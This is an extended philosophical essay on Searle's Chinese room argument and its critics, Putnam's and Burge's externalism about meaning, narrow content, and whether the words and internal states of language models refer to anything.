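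Many critics object that a running computer is more than syntax. Unlike a program on a shelf, a running program changes voltages in a physical machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Chalmers's parody of Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax does not suffice for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe does not suffice for making a cake. The parody shows that a premise true only of programs in the abstract can't support a conclusion about running programs.

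Searle had an answer to this. If strong AI is true, any two systems that run the right program have minds, so causal powers that only one of them has are irrelevant. The same program could run on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, as Joseph Weizenbaum had shown in detail. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the properties of silicon are important. But in all these systems, the parts cause one another to change in the pattern the program specifies, and a believer in strong AI thinks this pattern of causes is enough for a mind. The definitions of "syntax" and "semantics" don't show that it isn't, so Searle still needs the Chinese room argument.

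### Does the whole system understand?

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do all the calculations in his head. He would then contain the entire system but still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also finds it absurd that a man and some "bits of paper" could together understand Chinese if the man alone does not.

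Replying in The New York Review of Books to Searle's 1982 review, Dennett took the phrase "bits of paper" as a sign that Searle had misunderstood the systems reply. The phrase makes the system sound simpler than it could be. Schank's programs could answer a few questions about restaurants, but a program that passed for a native speaker would have to handle almost any subject.

John McCarthy, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), compares the man who has memorised the rules to Mr Hyde, and the process he carries out in his head to Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thinks Jekyll does, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

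David Cole later developed a similar idea. Suppose someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle, because they would come from the program and its database. If Searle also ran a program that answered questions in Korean, its answers might express quite different opinions and include a denial of knowing any Chinese. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, that understanding belongs to a mind distinct from Searle's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that Searle's work could create an understanding that has no effect on his consciousness.

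Searle answered a version of this suggestion in 1980 by saying that the man's English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while his Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man knows about the characters, and the question is whether the process he carries out amounts to knowing anything more. Searle also assumes that if part of a person understands something, the person understands it too. Jack Copeland's counterexample is that parts of our brains may solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve one ourselves.

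Searle also asks what reason we have to think that the system understands Chinese. If the reason is only that it has the right input and output with a program in between, he thinks we would have to say that a stomach understands too, since we can describe digestion as information processing. The comparison is weak, because nobody has found an interpretation of digestion on which it answers questions sensibly. But he is right that the systems reply provides no positive evidence of understanding. Its defenders need such evidence to establish strong AI, but they can reject Searle's argument without it, because he was supposed to prove that the system *doesn't* understand.

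### Cameras, arms and legs

Perhaps the man doesn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means because nothing in the room connects it with hamburgers. According to the robot reply, a computer could understand the word if it controlled a robot that saw through a camera, moved about and ate. Searle points out that anyone who says this concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know this and follows the rules as before. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states.

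In his 1980 commentary on Searle's paper, Fodor willingly conceded that running the same program as a brain does not suffice for having its beliefs. But he thought that a robot could have beliefs about the world if its symbols had the right causal connections to things. He did not count a connection through a man in the robot's head as one of these, but its failure doesn't show that every other connection would fail. William Lycan, in a commentary that McClamrock quotes, applied the same reasoning to people. He argued that a brain state's formal properties alone don't give it content either, and that what it represents depends partly on the objects that caused it and on its social context.

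In 1991 Fodor went further and denied that the man in the room runs the program. He now held that in a real implementation each symbol must directly cause the next step, with no person in between. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had received. He had a point, since people can do long division by following the rules on paper, and it would be odd to deny that they are carrying out the procedure. Fodor's earlier reply did not depend on his 1991 claim.

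Searle replied to the 1980 commentaries that, to interpret a symbol, the man would need some awareness of its causal relation to the world. But no neuron in Ava's brain is aware that it is responding to Venus. If her thoughts can be about Venus anyway, the parts of a robot don't need to know what its symbols stand for.

The robot reply lacks an account of which causal connections are the right ones, and Fodor admitted that nobody knew. Dretske, Millikan and Fodor all tried to provide one, but each of their theories has unsolved problems. Still, to show that no theory of this kind could succeed, Searle needs a better argument than the man's ignorance of where his symbols come from.

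### Neurons and water pipes

Suppose instead that the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. Searle thinks this is an odd suggestion from a believer in strong AI, since the hope was to understand the mind without studying the brain. He imagines a man who operates a system of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and the Chinese answers come out of the pipes. Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, nor do the two together, because the pipes reproduce the formal structure of the neuron firings but not the brain's power to produce intentional states.

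In the original example, Searle could report that he didn't understand Chinese, but he can't report this for the pipes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we have to rely on our intuition that waterworks don't understand anything. A similar intuition could mislead us about brains, since no single neuron understands Chinese either. Steven Pinker mentions a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because our heads are full of meat.

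Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low to see. The man in the room is likewise far slower than a brain. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) argues that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to react is not intelligent in practice. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and he seems to be right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

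Zenon Pylyshyn's commentary describes a person whose brain cells are replaced, a few at a time, by chips with the same inputs and outputs. She would go on talking exactly as before, but if Searle is right, she would eventually stop meaning anything by her words. Searle has to say what she would have lost, though not exactly when, since understanding might fade gradually.

Searle also argues that expecting understanding from a simulation confuses simulation with duplication. Nobody gets wet in a simulated rainstorm, and a simulation of lactation produces no milk. However, a computer that simulates a clerk adding up a bill does produce the right total. The comparison with rainstorms doesn't settle whether understanding is like milk, as Searle thinks, or like the total, as functionalists think.

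Searle concedes more to the "combination reply", which describes a robot that has a simulated brain and behaves exactly like a human being. He agrees that it would be rational to ascribe intentionality to such a robot as long as we knew nothing more about it, but says we should stop when we learn that a formal program accounts for its behaviour. I think Searle has the greater burden here, because the robot has everything that people have except the biological material, and he has not identified which feature of that material matters.

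### Brains and consciousness

Searle holds that intentionality is a biological phenomenon, and that it is as likely to depend on biochemistry as lactation and photosynthesis are. Philosophers call his view biological naturalism. Brains have original intentionality because of their causal powers, while computers have only the intentionality that programmers and users lend them. (He later argued that a machine performs computations only relative to an observer.)

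Searle leaves it to science to find out which causal powers produce intentionality. He says that any mechanism capable of producing it must have causal powers equal to the brain's, but he intends this as a trivial consequence of the claim that brains produce it. The principle doesn't exclude any particular machine until somebody discovers what those powers are.

Consciousness seems to be a large part of what he has in mind. In "What Is an Intentional State?" (1979), which McClamrock quotes, Searle wrote that only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional states, and that the agent must always be able in principle to bring an intentional state to consciousness. In 1990 he called this the connection principle. When Ava is asleep, she still believes that Venus is bright. On Searle's view, the state of her sleeping brain counts as a belief because it could give rise to a conscious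 thought.

The principle conflicts with much of cognitive science. To explain how people form sentences, linguists ascribe rules to them that no speaker can discover by introspection. Searle concluded that such rules are not mental states. Many cognitive scientists instead take the success of these explanations as evidence that some states have content but can never become conscious. The phrase "in principle" is also unclear. If a brain injury stops someone from recalling a belief, the belief might still count as accessible because surgery could restore it. But perhaps a different operation could make people aware of the rules of their grammar too.

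If Searle is right, a machine needs consciousness before it can have any beliefs. In "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely along current lines but becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. If both Seth and Searle are right, today's computers probably have no beliefs. But someone could accept Seth's view of consciousness and still think that an unconscious machine can have states with content.

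### McClamrock's two charges of confusion

McClamrock accuses Searle of confusing cognitivism with behaviourism. Much of the Chinese room's appeal comes from the match between the man's answers and those of a native speaker, but McClamrock's cognitivist never claimed that this match was enough for understanding. The description of the room gives no reason to think that it processes information the way any human does.

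Searle anticipated this objection. He wrote that his argument doesn't depend on the possibility that two machines produce the same answers by different methods, because a man could follow *any* formal method without understanding. McClamrock accepts that Searle means to reject cognitivism in the strong sense as well. The objection therefore misdescribes Searle's thesis, but it is a good criticism of his evidence. It seems most obvious that the room doesn't understand when we imagine it running a crude program like Schank's, and less obvious when the program shares most of a person's internal organisation.

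According to McClamrock, Searle also confuses content with the felt quality of experience. Searle thinks that a brain in a vat could have exactly the same intentional states as he has. McClamrock replies that this is not enough for Searle's purposes. If the content of our thoughts depends only on what happens inside our brains, then even a brain that had *always* been in a vat could have those states. McClamrock suspects that we find this plausible because we imagine its experiences feeling the same as ours.

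To separate content from feeling, he describes a planet just like Earth except that grass is red and roses are green. The inhabitants have natural lenses over their eyes that swap the two colours. When an alien called Bob looks at a green rose, his brain is in the same state as that of his double on Earth, also called Bob, who is looking at a red one. The aliens also use the word "red" for the colour of their roses. Both Bobs think "That's red", and their experiences feel the same, but the alien's thought is true only if he is looking at something green. If an alien child on Earth asked for a "red" toy and we gave him a red one, he would not get the green one he wanted.

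So neither a person's brain state nor how things look to her determines what she is thinking about. Searle could reply, as he did to Putnam's Twin Earth, that each thinker's experience refers to itself, so each Bob is thinking of whatever colour typically causes *his* experiences of this kind. But then the thinker's surroundings help determine which colour he is thinking about, as the robot reply implies.

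McClamrock's example is compatible with the connection principle, because consciousness could be necessary for having beliefs even if it doesn't determine what they are about. But the example weakens Searle's case for looking only inside the brain to find out how a thought comes to be about its object.

### Rapaport's defence of syntax

Fodor, Lycan and McClamrock agree with Searle that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. But William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, argues in "Syntactic Semantics" (1988) that the right kind of syntax is enough for understanding language.

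Rapaport treats semantics as a relation between representations inside a system, rather than the usual relation between words and things in the world. He would say that when Ava learns the word "hamburger", her brain contains one representation of the word and another of the hamburger she sees, and she connects the word with the hamburger by connecting the two representations. Both are internal to her, so a system could make the same connection by responding only to their form. In 2006 Rapaport applied this idea to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. She learned what "water" meant when her teacher spelled the word into one of her hands while water ran over the other. He held that she connected two internal representations, one from each hand.

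More generally, Rapaport thinks we understand one set of symbols by interpreting it in terms of another that we already understand. This can't go on forever, so we must understand some symbols without interpreting them in terms of others. He thinks this basic kind of understanding consists in being able to manipulate the symbols according to their own rules.

Rapaport also describes a Korean scholar who knows no English but has read Shakespeare in excellent Korean translations. The scholar writes articles about Shakespeare in Korean, other people translate them into English, and experts admire them. The scholar clearly understands Shakespeare, which for Rapaport shows that someone can understand a subject without knowing the language in which others read his work on it.

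Neal Jahren defended Searle in "Can Semantics Be Syntactic?" (1990). He changed the Chinese room to meet Rapaport's requirements and argued that the man would still not understand. He also accused Rapaport of circularity, because Rapaport's arguments seem convincing only to someone who already accepts the foundations of strong AI. This complaint is reasonable both for the Korean scholar, who understands Shakespeare because he understands Korean, and for the claim that basic understanding consists in manipulating symbols by their rules, since Searle denies that claim. Rapaport could reply that Searle's third premise also begs the question, against strong AI.

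Rapaport's theory faces another difficulty even if neither side begs the question. McClamrock's two Bobs illustrate that the connections inside a system could stay the same even if different things in the world caused its inputs. The theory may explain how a system relates its representations to one another, but not why one of them stands for hamburgers rather than something else.

### Language models

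Schank's programmers wrote their rules and scripts by hand. A language model's behaviour depends instead on its weights, which are numbers that a training algorithm adjusts until the model predicts text well. To choose the next word or piece of a word, the model converts the text so far into lists of numbers and combines them with the weights, mostly by multiplication and addition.

A man who knew no Chinese could do this arithmetic by hand. If a model had a trillion weights and used each once for each piece of text, he would need about two trillion operations per piece, which would take over 60,000 years at one per second. He would not learn any Chinese from it. Searle applied his argument to every formal program, so it doesn't matter to him whether programmers wrote the rules or training produced them.

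The Churchlands thought in 1990 that Searle was right about programs like Schank's but wrong about neural networks, which work more like brains. Andy Clark took a similar position. Researchers can study a network's internal organisation, which is relevant to whether it has anything like beliefs. But a neural network on an ordinary computer is still a program, so its differences from Schank's programs answer Searle only if some patterns of computation suffice for understanding.

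We also can't settle the question by asking the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered "yes" when asked whether it understood English words. When asked about Searle's argument, it replied that it did not truly understand meaning in the human sense. Neither answer is good evidence, because a model could learn to produce either from what people have written about understanding and Searle.

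A model that has cameras, controls a robot or uses software tools has connections to the world that don't depend on a human reader. For example, a model that turns on a greenhouse heater whenever a thermometer reading is low responds to the temperature even if nobody looks at its output. Searle would answer that the thermometer only supplies more numbers. But the heat receptors in a person's skin only supply more nerve impulses, so he needs some other reason to treat the two cases differently. His reason would presumably be that the person is conscious and the model is not.

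A body may not make the difference either. In "The Vector Grounding Problem" (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a model's states can refer to things in the world if they have suitable causal connections to those things and a history that gives them the function of carrying information about them. They think training could give even a text-only model such states, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Their theory, like Millikan's, needs to explain which function training has given a state when several would account for the model's success equally well.

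Some sceptics say that ChatGPT has only derived intentionality, because its words are about things only through the people who wrote its training data and read its answers. Dennett reports that Fodor once dismissed an example of an artefact by saying that Searle was right that "artifacts like that" have no original intentionality. Dennett denies that humans have original intentionality either. He imagines someone who wants to hibernate until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to keep him safe. The robot must find energy, avoid dangers and form plans that its builder never thought of. Dennett argues that if the robot's goals are merely derived because it exists to serve its builder, then ours are too, because natural selection designed us to preserve our genes.

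Searle can reply that genes have no purposes, so we can't have borrowed ours from them. This is a good reply, but it implies that a process with no intentionality can produce creatures that have original intentionality. If so, it is hard to see why a designer's involvement would prevent an artificial system from ever acquiring it.

In "Going Whole Hog", Cappelen and Dever discuss several things that sceptics say language models lack, including intrinsic intentionality, bodies and semantic grounding. They reply either that the models have the feature or that a thinker doesn't need it, and often support this by pointing out how much human capacities vary. This puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, who has to show both that ChatGPT's intentionality is entirely derived and that entirely derived intentionality is not enough for belief.

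This is a fair demand, since people also depend on others for much of what they mean. A child who has read that quarks have charge relies on physicists for her word "quark" to refer to anything, but we still say she believes that quarks have charge. A sceptic can answer that the child also has thoughts about her breakfast, whose content doesn't depend on anyone else in this way. To reply, Cappelen and Dever need either an example of a ChatGPT state whose content doesn't depend on people in this way, or an argument that a believer doesn't need such states.

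## Does what a thought is about depend on the world outside the thinker? Putnam's objection

Hilary Putnam considered the child who depends on physicists for what her word "quark" refers to a typical speaker. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), he argued that what people's words refer to depends partly on other speakers and partly on the physical world, so two people who are exactly alike on the inside can mean different things. If so, a complete description of a brain's or computer's internal processes does not determine what its states are about.

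Putnam attacked two assumptions. The first is that knowing a word's meaning is being in a certain psychological state, which a person could be in whatever her surroundings. The second is that a word's meaning determines what it refers to. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must refer to the same things.

### Twin Earth, elms and arthritis

Imagine that Ava lives in 1750, before anyone knows the chemical composition of water. Twin Earth is a distant planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and wells is not H₂O but something with a long formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. Ava has a double there who is in exactly the same internal states and also says "water". Ava's word refers to H₂O and her double's refers to XYZ, although neither of them could tell the liquids apart. If a traveller brought Ava a glass of XYZ and she called it water,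 she would be wrong. (Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the two could not be perfect duplicates, but the example would work as well with a substance that bodies lack.)

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, hold that the chemists who analysed water discovered something about it and did not change what the word meant. They therefore reject the view that the word covered both liquids in 1750 and that its meaning narrowed after the analysis.

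What a speaker's words refer to also depends on other speakers. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his idea of each was the same. Yet if he had pointed to an elm and said "That is a beech", he would have said something false. His words "elm" and "beech" referred to different trees because he was willing to defer to people who can tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour and thought that every linguistic community has one.

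Tyler Burge extended the argument from the reference of words to the content of beliefs in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). He describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, but comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same internal history, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. There he says the same words and is right. Burge concludes that in the second community the patient does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, since nobody there has the concept of arthritis. His beliefs differ between the two cases only because other people use the word differently.

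A critic can say that the first patient is wrong only about the word "arthritis", and that he has the same belief about his thigh in both communities. But the patient takes the doctor's correction as news about his disease, and asks what else might be wrong with his leg. Most people also misunderstand some of the words they use, and if every such misunderstanding changed the content of their beliefs, they would lack many of the beliefs we ordinarily ascribe to them.

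### An ant, a vat and a typing machine

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam argued that no representation is about anything by its own nature. In his example, an ant crawls across sand and by chance leaves a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not mean to depict him, so the line is not a picture of him, though a passer-by could use it as one.

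Putnam thought the same was true of mental images. Suppose people on a planet without trees find a sheet of paper on which spilled paint happens to look exactly like a tree. Their mental images of it could match our images of trees without being images of trees. He called theories that deny this "magical" because they posit a connection between a thought and its object that nothing explains.

Putnam imagines that all conscious creatures are, and always have been, brains in a vat. Automatic machinery that came into existence by accident stimulates their nerves just as a normal world would. The brains seem to see trees and to talk to one another about them. But no tree has ever had anything to do with their use of the word "tree", so Putnam thinks the word refers at most to the images they experience, or to the machine states that produce them. Their word "vat" does not refer to real vats either.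 When one of them thinks "We are brains in a vat", its thought is not about the vat that contains it, and the thought is false. Putnam concludes that nobody could be right in thinking that they had always been in this situation.

This leaves open the possibility that surgeons put Ava's brain in a vat last week, since her words acquired their reference before the operation. But it conflicts with Searle's claim that a brain in a vat could have all of his intentional states. McClamrock shows how strong that claim is by imagining that particles moving at random in space form the brain and its vat. That brain would have no past contact with the world or evolutionary history to give its states their content.

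Putnam applied similar reasoning to computers. Turing had proposed testing a machine's intelligence by asking whether a judge who exchanges typed messages with it can tell it from a person. In Putnam's "Turing test for reference", the judge tries to find out whether her partner's words refer to things as hers do. Putnam imagined a machine that passes although it has no sense organs and can do nothing but type. It talks fluently about apples but could not recognise one. Seeing an apple can lead a person to talk about apples, and talking about them can lead to a trip to the shop. The machine can only respond to sentences with other sentences. Two such machines could go on conversing even if the rest of the world disappeared.

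The machine has some causal connection with apples, because its designers have seen them. Putnam thought this connection was too weak, mainly because the machine would talk the same way whether or not apples still existed. He concluded that its word "apple" does not refer to apples, just as the ant's line does not depict Churchill.

These cases create a problem for any theory that identifies beliefs by their internal form alone. Ava and her double have inner symbols of the same form and process them in the same way, so on such a theory they have the same beliefs. Yet if each thinks "That is water" about the same glass of H₂O, Ava is right and her double is wrong. Either they have different beliefs, and the theory fails to distinguish them, or they share a belief whose truth depends on something the theory leaves out. The argument applies equally to brains, so it does not show that computers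 cannot have beliefs.

### Narrow content

In "Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology" (1980), Jerry Fodor argued that mental processes have access only to the forms of representations. He called this the formality condition and concluded that psychologists should explain how people think without considering whether their thoughts are true or what they refer to. One of his examples was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for answering questions about coloured blocks and moving them on command. The blocks did not exist, so any beliefs the program had about them were false, but its computations would have been the same if those beliefs had been true.

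Fodor also doubted that there could be a science of how thoughts relate to their objects. To state laws about people's thoughts of salt, psychologists would need to know what salt is, and chemists had to discover that. A general theory would require the same knowledge of everything anyone can think about, so psychologists would have to wait for all the other sciences to finish.

Stephen Stich also argued for ignoring the surroundings. If someone replaced Ava with her double, the double would do whatever Ava would have done. A difference that affects neither behaviour nor the internal structure that produces it should not matter to psychology.

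But psychologists often explain behaviour by citing the content of beliefs. Ava goes to the well because she believes it contains water. If her double goes to a well for the same reason, they must share some kind of content, which philosophers call narrow content. McClamrock explains it by adapting David Kaplan's account of words like "I" and "now". When Ava and her double each think "I have a headache", their thoughts are about different people, but in one sense they mean the same thing. Kaplan calls this shared meaning "character", a rule that gives the referent of "I" in each context.

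Putnam had already compared "water" with such words. If the comparison is right, the narrow content of "water" is a function *f* from surroundings to reference:

*f*(Earth) = H₂O

*f*(Twin Earth) = XYZ

The thinker's internal state determines the function, and her surroundings determine which value it takes.

In "Other Bodies", Burge objected that "water", unlike "I", does not change its reference from one occasion to the next in English. Its reference changes only if we consider a different language, and by that standard every word would be like "I". Another community might use "bachelor" for male hogs, but that does not make our word depend on context. McClamrock replies that people who used "bachelor" for hogs would have different concepts and rules for the word, so they would differ from us internally. Ava and her double do not differ internally. If we hold the thinker's internal state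 fixed, rather than her language, "water" can still change its reference, but Burge's example gives no reason to think "bachelor" can.

This answers Burge's objection, but narrow content remains hard to describe. "The clear liquid around here" is not an adequate translation, because other liquids are clear too. McClamrock suggests that part of the narrow content of "water" may be a perceptual stereotype, such as how water looks and tastes, rather than anything we could put into words. Narrow content also differs from content in the usual philosophical sense because it has no truth conditions of its own. Until we specify Ava's surroundings, her state does not represent the world as being one way rather than another.

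### Silver, aluminium and sameness of meaning

Exact duplicates share their narrow content, but real people are never exact duplicates. A useful theory must let us determine when people who differ in many of their beliefs still mean the same thing by a word. Putnam argued in "Computational Psychology and Interpretation Theory" that we cannot determine this once we set reference aside.

Putnam's example is an imaginary country called Ruritania, where "grug" means silver in the north and aluminium in the south. Northern pots are normally silver and southern pots are normally aluminium. Elmer grows up in the north and Oscar in the south. As small children they are alike in every relevant way, and both know that pots are made of grug, so the word has the same narrow content for both. As adults, each knows many facts that distinguish his metal from the other's, so the narrow contents differ. Yet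 each has only learned more about grug, and neither ever started using the word in a new sense.

The case is easy to describe in terms of reference. Elmer's word referred to silver all along, so he was learning about silver. Without reference, we have only the word's conceptual role, the pattern of inferences that connects it with other words and thoughts. That role changes whenever Elmer learns anything about grug, and Putnam saw no principled way to decide which changes alter the word's meaning and which only add information.

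Fodor replied, in papers that McClamrock discusses, that two people share a concept if their symbols respond to the same property under ideal conditions. Conditions are ideal when their minds work as they evolved to and all the relevant facts are available to them. A blind person and a sighted person could then share the concept of water, although they detect water in different ways.

But evolution did not design anyone to recognise aeroplanes. Fodor answered that selection can favour a general ability that also covers new cases, as an ability to add covers 27 + 54 even if none of our ancestors ever did that sum. McClamrock replied that selection does not favour a general ability over a limited one that would have been just as useful. If our ancestors only needed to count their children, and never had more than ten, selection did not favour people who could count beyond ten over people who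 could not.

McClamrock also asks whether the facts in plain view include how doctors use the word "arthritis". If they do, Burge's patient has different concepts in the two communities even though he is internally the same in both, which narrow content was supposed to rule out. If they don't, someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh may respond to a different property from someone who thinks it occurs only in joints. Small differences of opinion would then produce different concepts again.

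McClamrock proposes treating sameness of meaning as a scientific idealisation. Physicists explain real gases with laws that are exactly true only of an ideal gas, and no sharp line separates gases that are close enough to ideal from those that are not. Similarly, a psychologist can choose one set of conceptual roles as the ideal and use it to explain anyone whose roles are similar enough.

McClamrock admits that the comparison with an ideal gas has weaknesses. An ideal gas is a natural choice because it leaves out complications such as the size of the particles, and we can say what makes a real gas more or less like it. There is no such natural choice of conceptual role for "chair", and Ned Block pointed out to him that it is hard to see how anyone could measure how close one conceptual role is to another. McClamrock suggests that each of us can use our own concepts as the ideal, just as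 we can legitimately choose any coordinate system that helps us explain and predict things.

This is plausible as a description of how people interpret each other, but it makes sameness of content depend partly on the interpreter, which is awkward for anyone who wants content to be a fact about the thinker alone. Like Stich's appeal to similarity, it is also hard to apply to machines, because a machine's conceptual roles could be definite and still be so unlike ours that our concepts are a poor standard for describing them.

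### Experiences that refer to their own causes

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle tried to explain reference without distinguishing two kinds of content. He argued that internal content does determine what a thought is about, because a perceptual experience refers partly to itself. If identical twins look at two identical-looking yellow station wagons, the first twin's experience is accurate only if a station wagon is causing *that very experience*, and the second twin's only if one is causing *hers*. The experiences feel the same but have different contents. Similarly, Ava's word "water" refers to whatever has the same structure as the stuff that causes certain experiences of hers, which is H₂O. XYZ causes her double's experiences, so her double's word refers to XYZ.

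McClamrock points out that the present experience cannot be enough to fix what a word refers to. If Ava mistakes a glass of rubbing alcohol for water, her word "water" does not start to refer to alcohol. Searle handles such cases by including earlier experiences. When a man recognises Sally, for example, he sees her as the woman he has always known as Sally.

McClamrock's human and alien Bobs create a further difficulty, because they share a brain state although one is looking at a red rose and the other at a green one. Searle could say that each uses "red" for the colour that *he* has always known as red, but neither way of reading this gives a correct account of when two people mean the same thing. If the meaning of "red" involves a particular person's experiences, no two people ever mean the same thing by it. If it involves only the general formula, "the colour that I have always known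 as red", the human and the alien mean the same thing, although one uses the word for red things and the other for green things.

The colour case is also harder than Twin Earth for a defender of narrow content. Ava and her double would treat a glass of either liquid the same way, so one explanation could fit them both. But a human child and an alien child who each think "I want a red one" will reach for different toys. To explain why, we need to know which colour each child wants, and the brain state they share when they have the thought does not determine this.

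McClamrock questions the role that Searle's biological theory gives to brain chemistry. If what a state means can vary while the brain's chemistry stays the same, it is unclear why chemistry should limit the possible meanings any more than computational structure does.

### Do language models' words refer?

A language model trained only on text resembles Putnam's typing machine, but Mandelkern and Linzen use his earlier arguments to defend the opposite conclusion. They compare two cases of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", which is false because Kurt Gödel proved it. In the first, ants happen to trace the sentence in the sand. In the second, a student named Luke sends it in a text message, having read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which made the same false claim. The ants' marks are not about anyone, but Luke's message is still about Peano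 because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

Suppose a language model learns the name from the same sentence. Sceptics say the model receives only the forms of words, and that form does not determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these forms have a history, which can determine reference even if the user knows nothing about that history. They think the main question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They take its ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it does, but do not claim to prove it.

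Luke can refer to Peano, who died in 1932, without any contact with him, so Putnam's objection that the typing machine would not notice if apples disappeared is not decisive here. But Luke has direct contact with many other things, and can borrow the reference of names against that background. A text-only model would have to borrow the reference of *all* its words. Putnam's examples do not settle whether this is possible, because the people in them also have direct contact with things. Ava drinks water, and Putnam had seen plenty of trees.

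Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept externalism but argue that reference also requires intentions, which they think language models lack. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that she sees the animal. Everyone else sees that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. What she said still seems false, which suggests that her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about. Borrowing a name requires an intention too. In Saul Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not using the name to refer to the emperor.

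These intentions need not be conscious or easy to put into words. Sita only needs a concept of the animal that helps to explain why she said "bat". Hattangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have anything similar. One reason they give is that a model converts text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment.

That is true only at the start of the process. The model repeatedly updates each vector to take account of the surrounding text (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The vector for "bat" can therefore differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket. This suggests that a model can distinguish the two uses, but not that either vector refers to anything.

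Hattangadi and Schoubye add that a model of this type can process text, images or protein sequences, and cannot detect which of these its vectors encode. But if Fodor is right, human thought also responds only to form. Anyone who accepts his theory needs some other reason to think that people's states have content and a model's do not.

Other philosophers try to do without the intention. Millière and Buckner report that Koch thinks a model's design can play the same role, since engineers build it to continue existing patterns of use, and that Pepp thinks mechanical repetition can be enough. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that existing externalist theories are too tailored to human beings. They propose that a name in an AI system can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received with that name in training. Hattangadi and Schoubye object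 that many people share a name. If most of the training data about "Muhammad" came from a famous boxer, a system that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) begin *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* with a machine that has no intentions, a faulty photocopier. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into it, the word "Shakespeare" on the copies still refers to him. A program can also produce new sentences that inherit meaning. Suppose it replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another at random. If it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original. If a program instead picks every word at random and happens to produce a sentence, the words may refer, but the sentence as a whole is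 an accident, like the ants' marks.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that much of what language models write gets its meaning from human text in a similar way. "Bibliotechnism" is their name for the view that language models are like libraries or printing presses and have no beliefs or intentions of their own.

Hattangadi and Schoubye doubt that language models preserve meaning. They imagine a language with the grammar of English but completely different meanings, whose speakers produce texts with the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would probably have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. This is a good reason to think the weights alone do not determine what the outputs mean. But an externalist would expect that, since Ava and her double have the same internal states and mean different things.

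New names are a more serious problem for bibliotechnism. A language model can make a picture out of keyboard characters, invent names for the picture's parts and use those names. Nobody has used them for those parts before, so their reference cannot come from the training data. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. A simple explanation is that the model intends each name to refer to a particular part. If interpretationism is true and this is the best explanation of the model's behaviour, then the model has those intentions. Lederman and Mahowald therefore think that anyone who considers interpretationism at all likely should count these cases as evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

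A defender of bibliotechnism could say that the names refer to nothing until a human reader adopts them. But two models could use the names in conversation with each other, and it would be odd if the names became meaningful only when a person read the transcript. Pepp suggests that a model might have a more basic ability to keep a particular object in mind, without having full beliefs or intentions.

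### What the internal states are about

The photocopier illustrates that a machine's words can refer to something even if none of its internal states do. Conversely, a state of the museum robot could represent rain even if the robot had no word for it. So even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about the words that language models produce, we need a separate argument that the models have internal states about Peano or apples.

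Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a model's states can get their meaning from their relations to one another. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists, and text contains much information about how concepts are related. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that the same pattern of relations can occur in systems that represent nothing. An electrical circuit that gives an output exactly when both inputs are on matches the logic of "and", but it need not mean "and".

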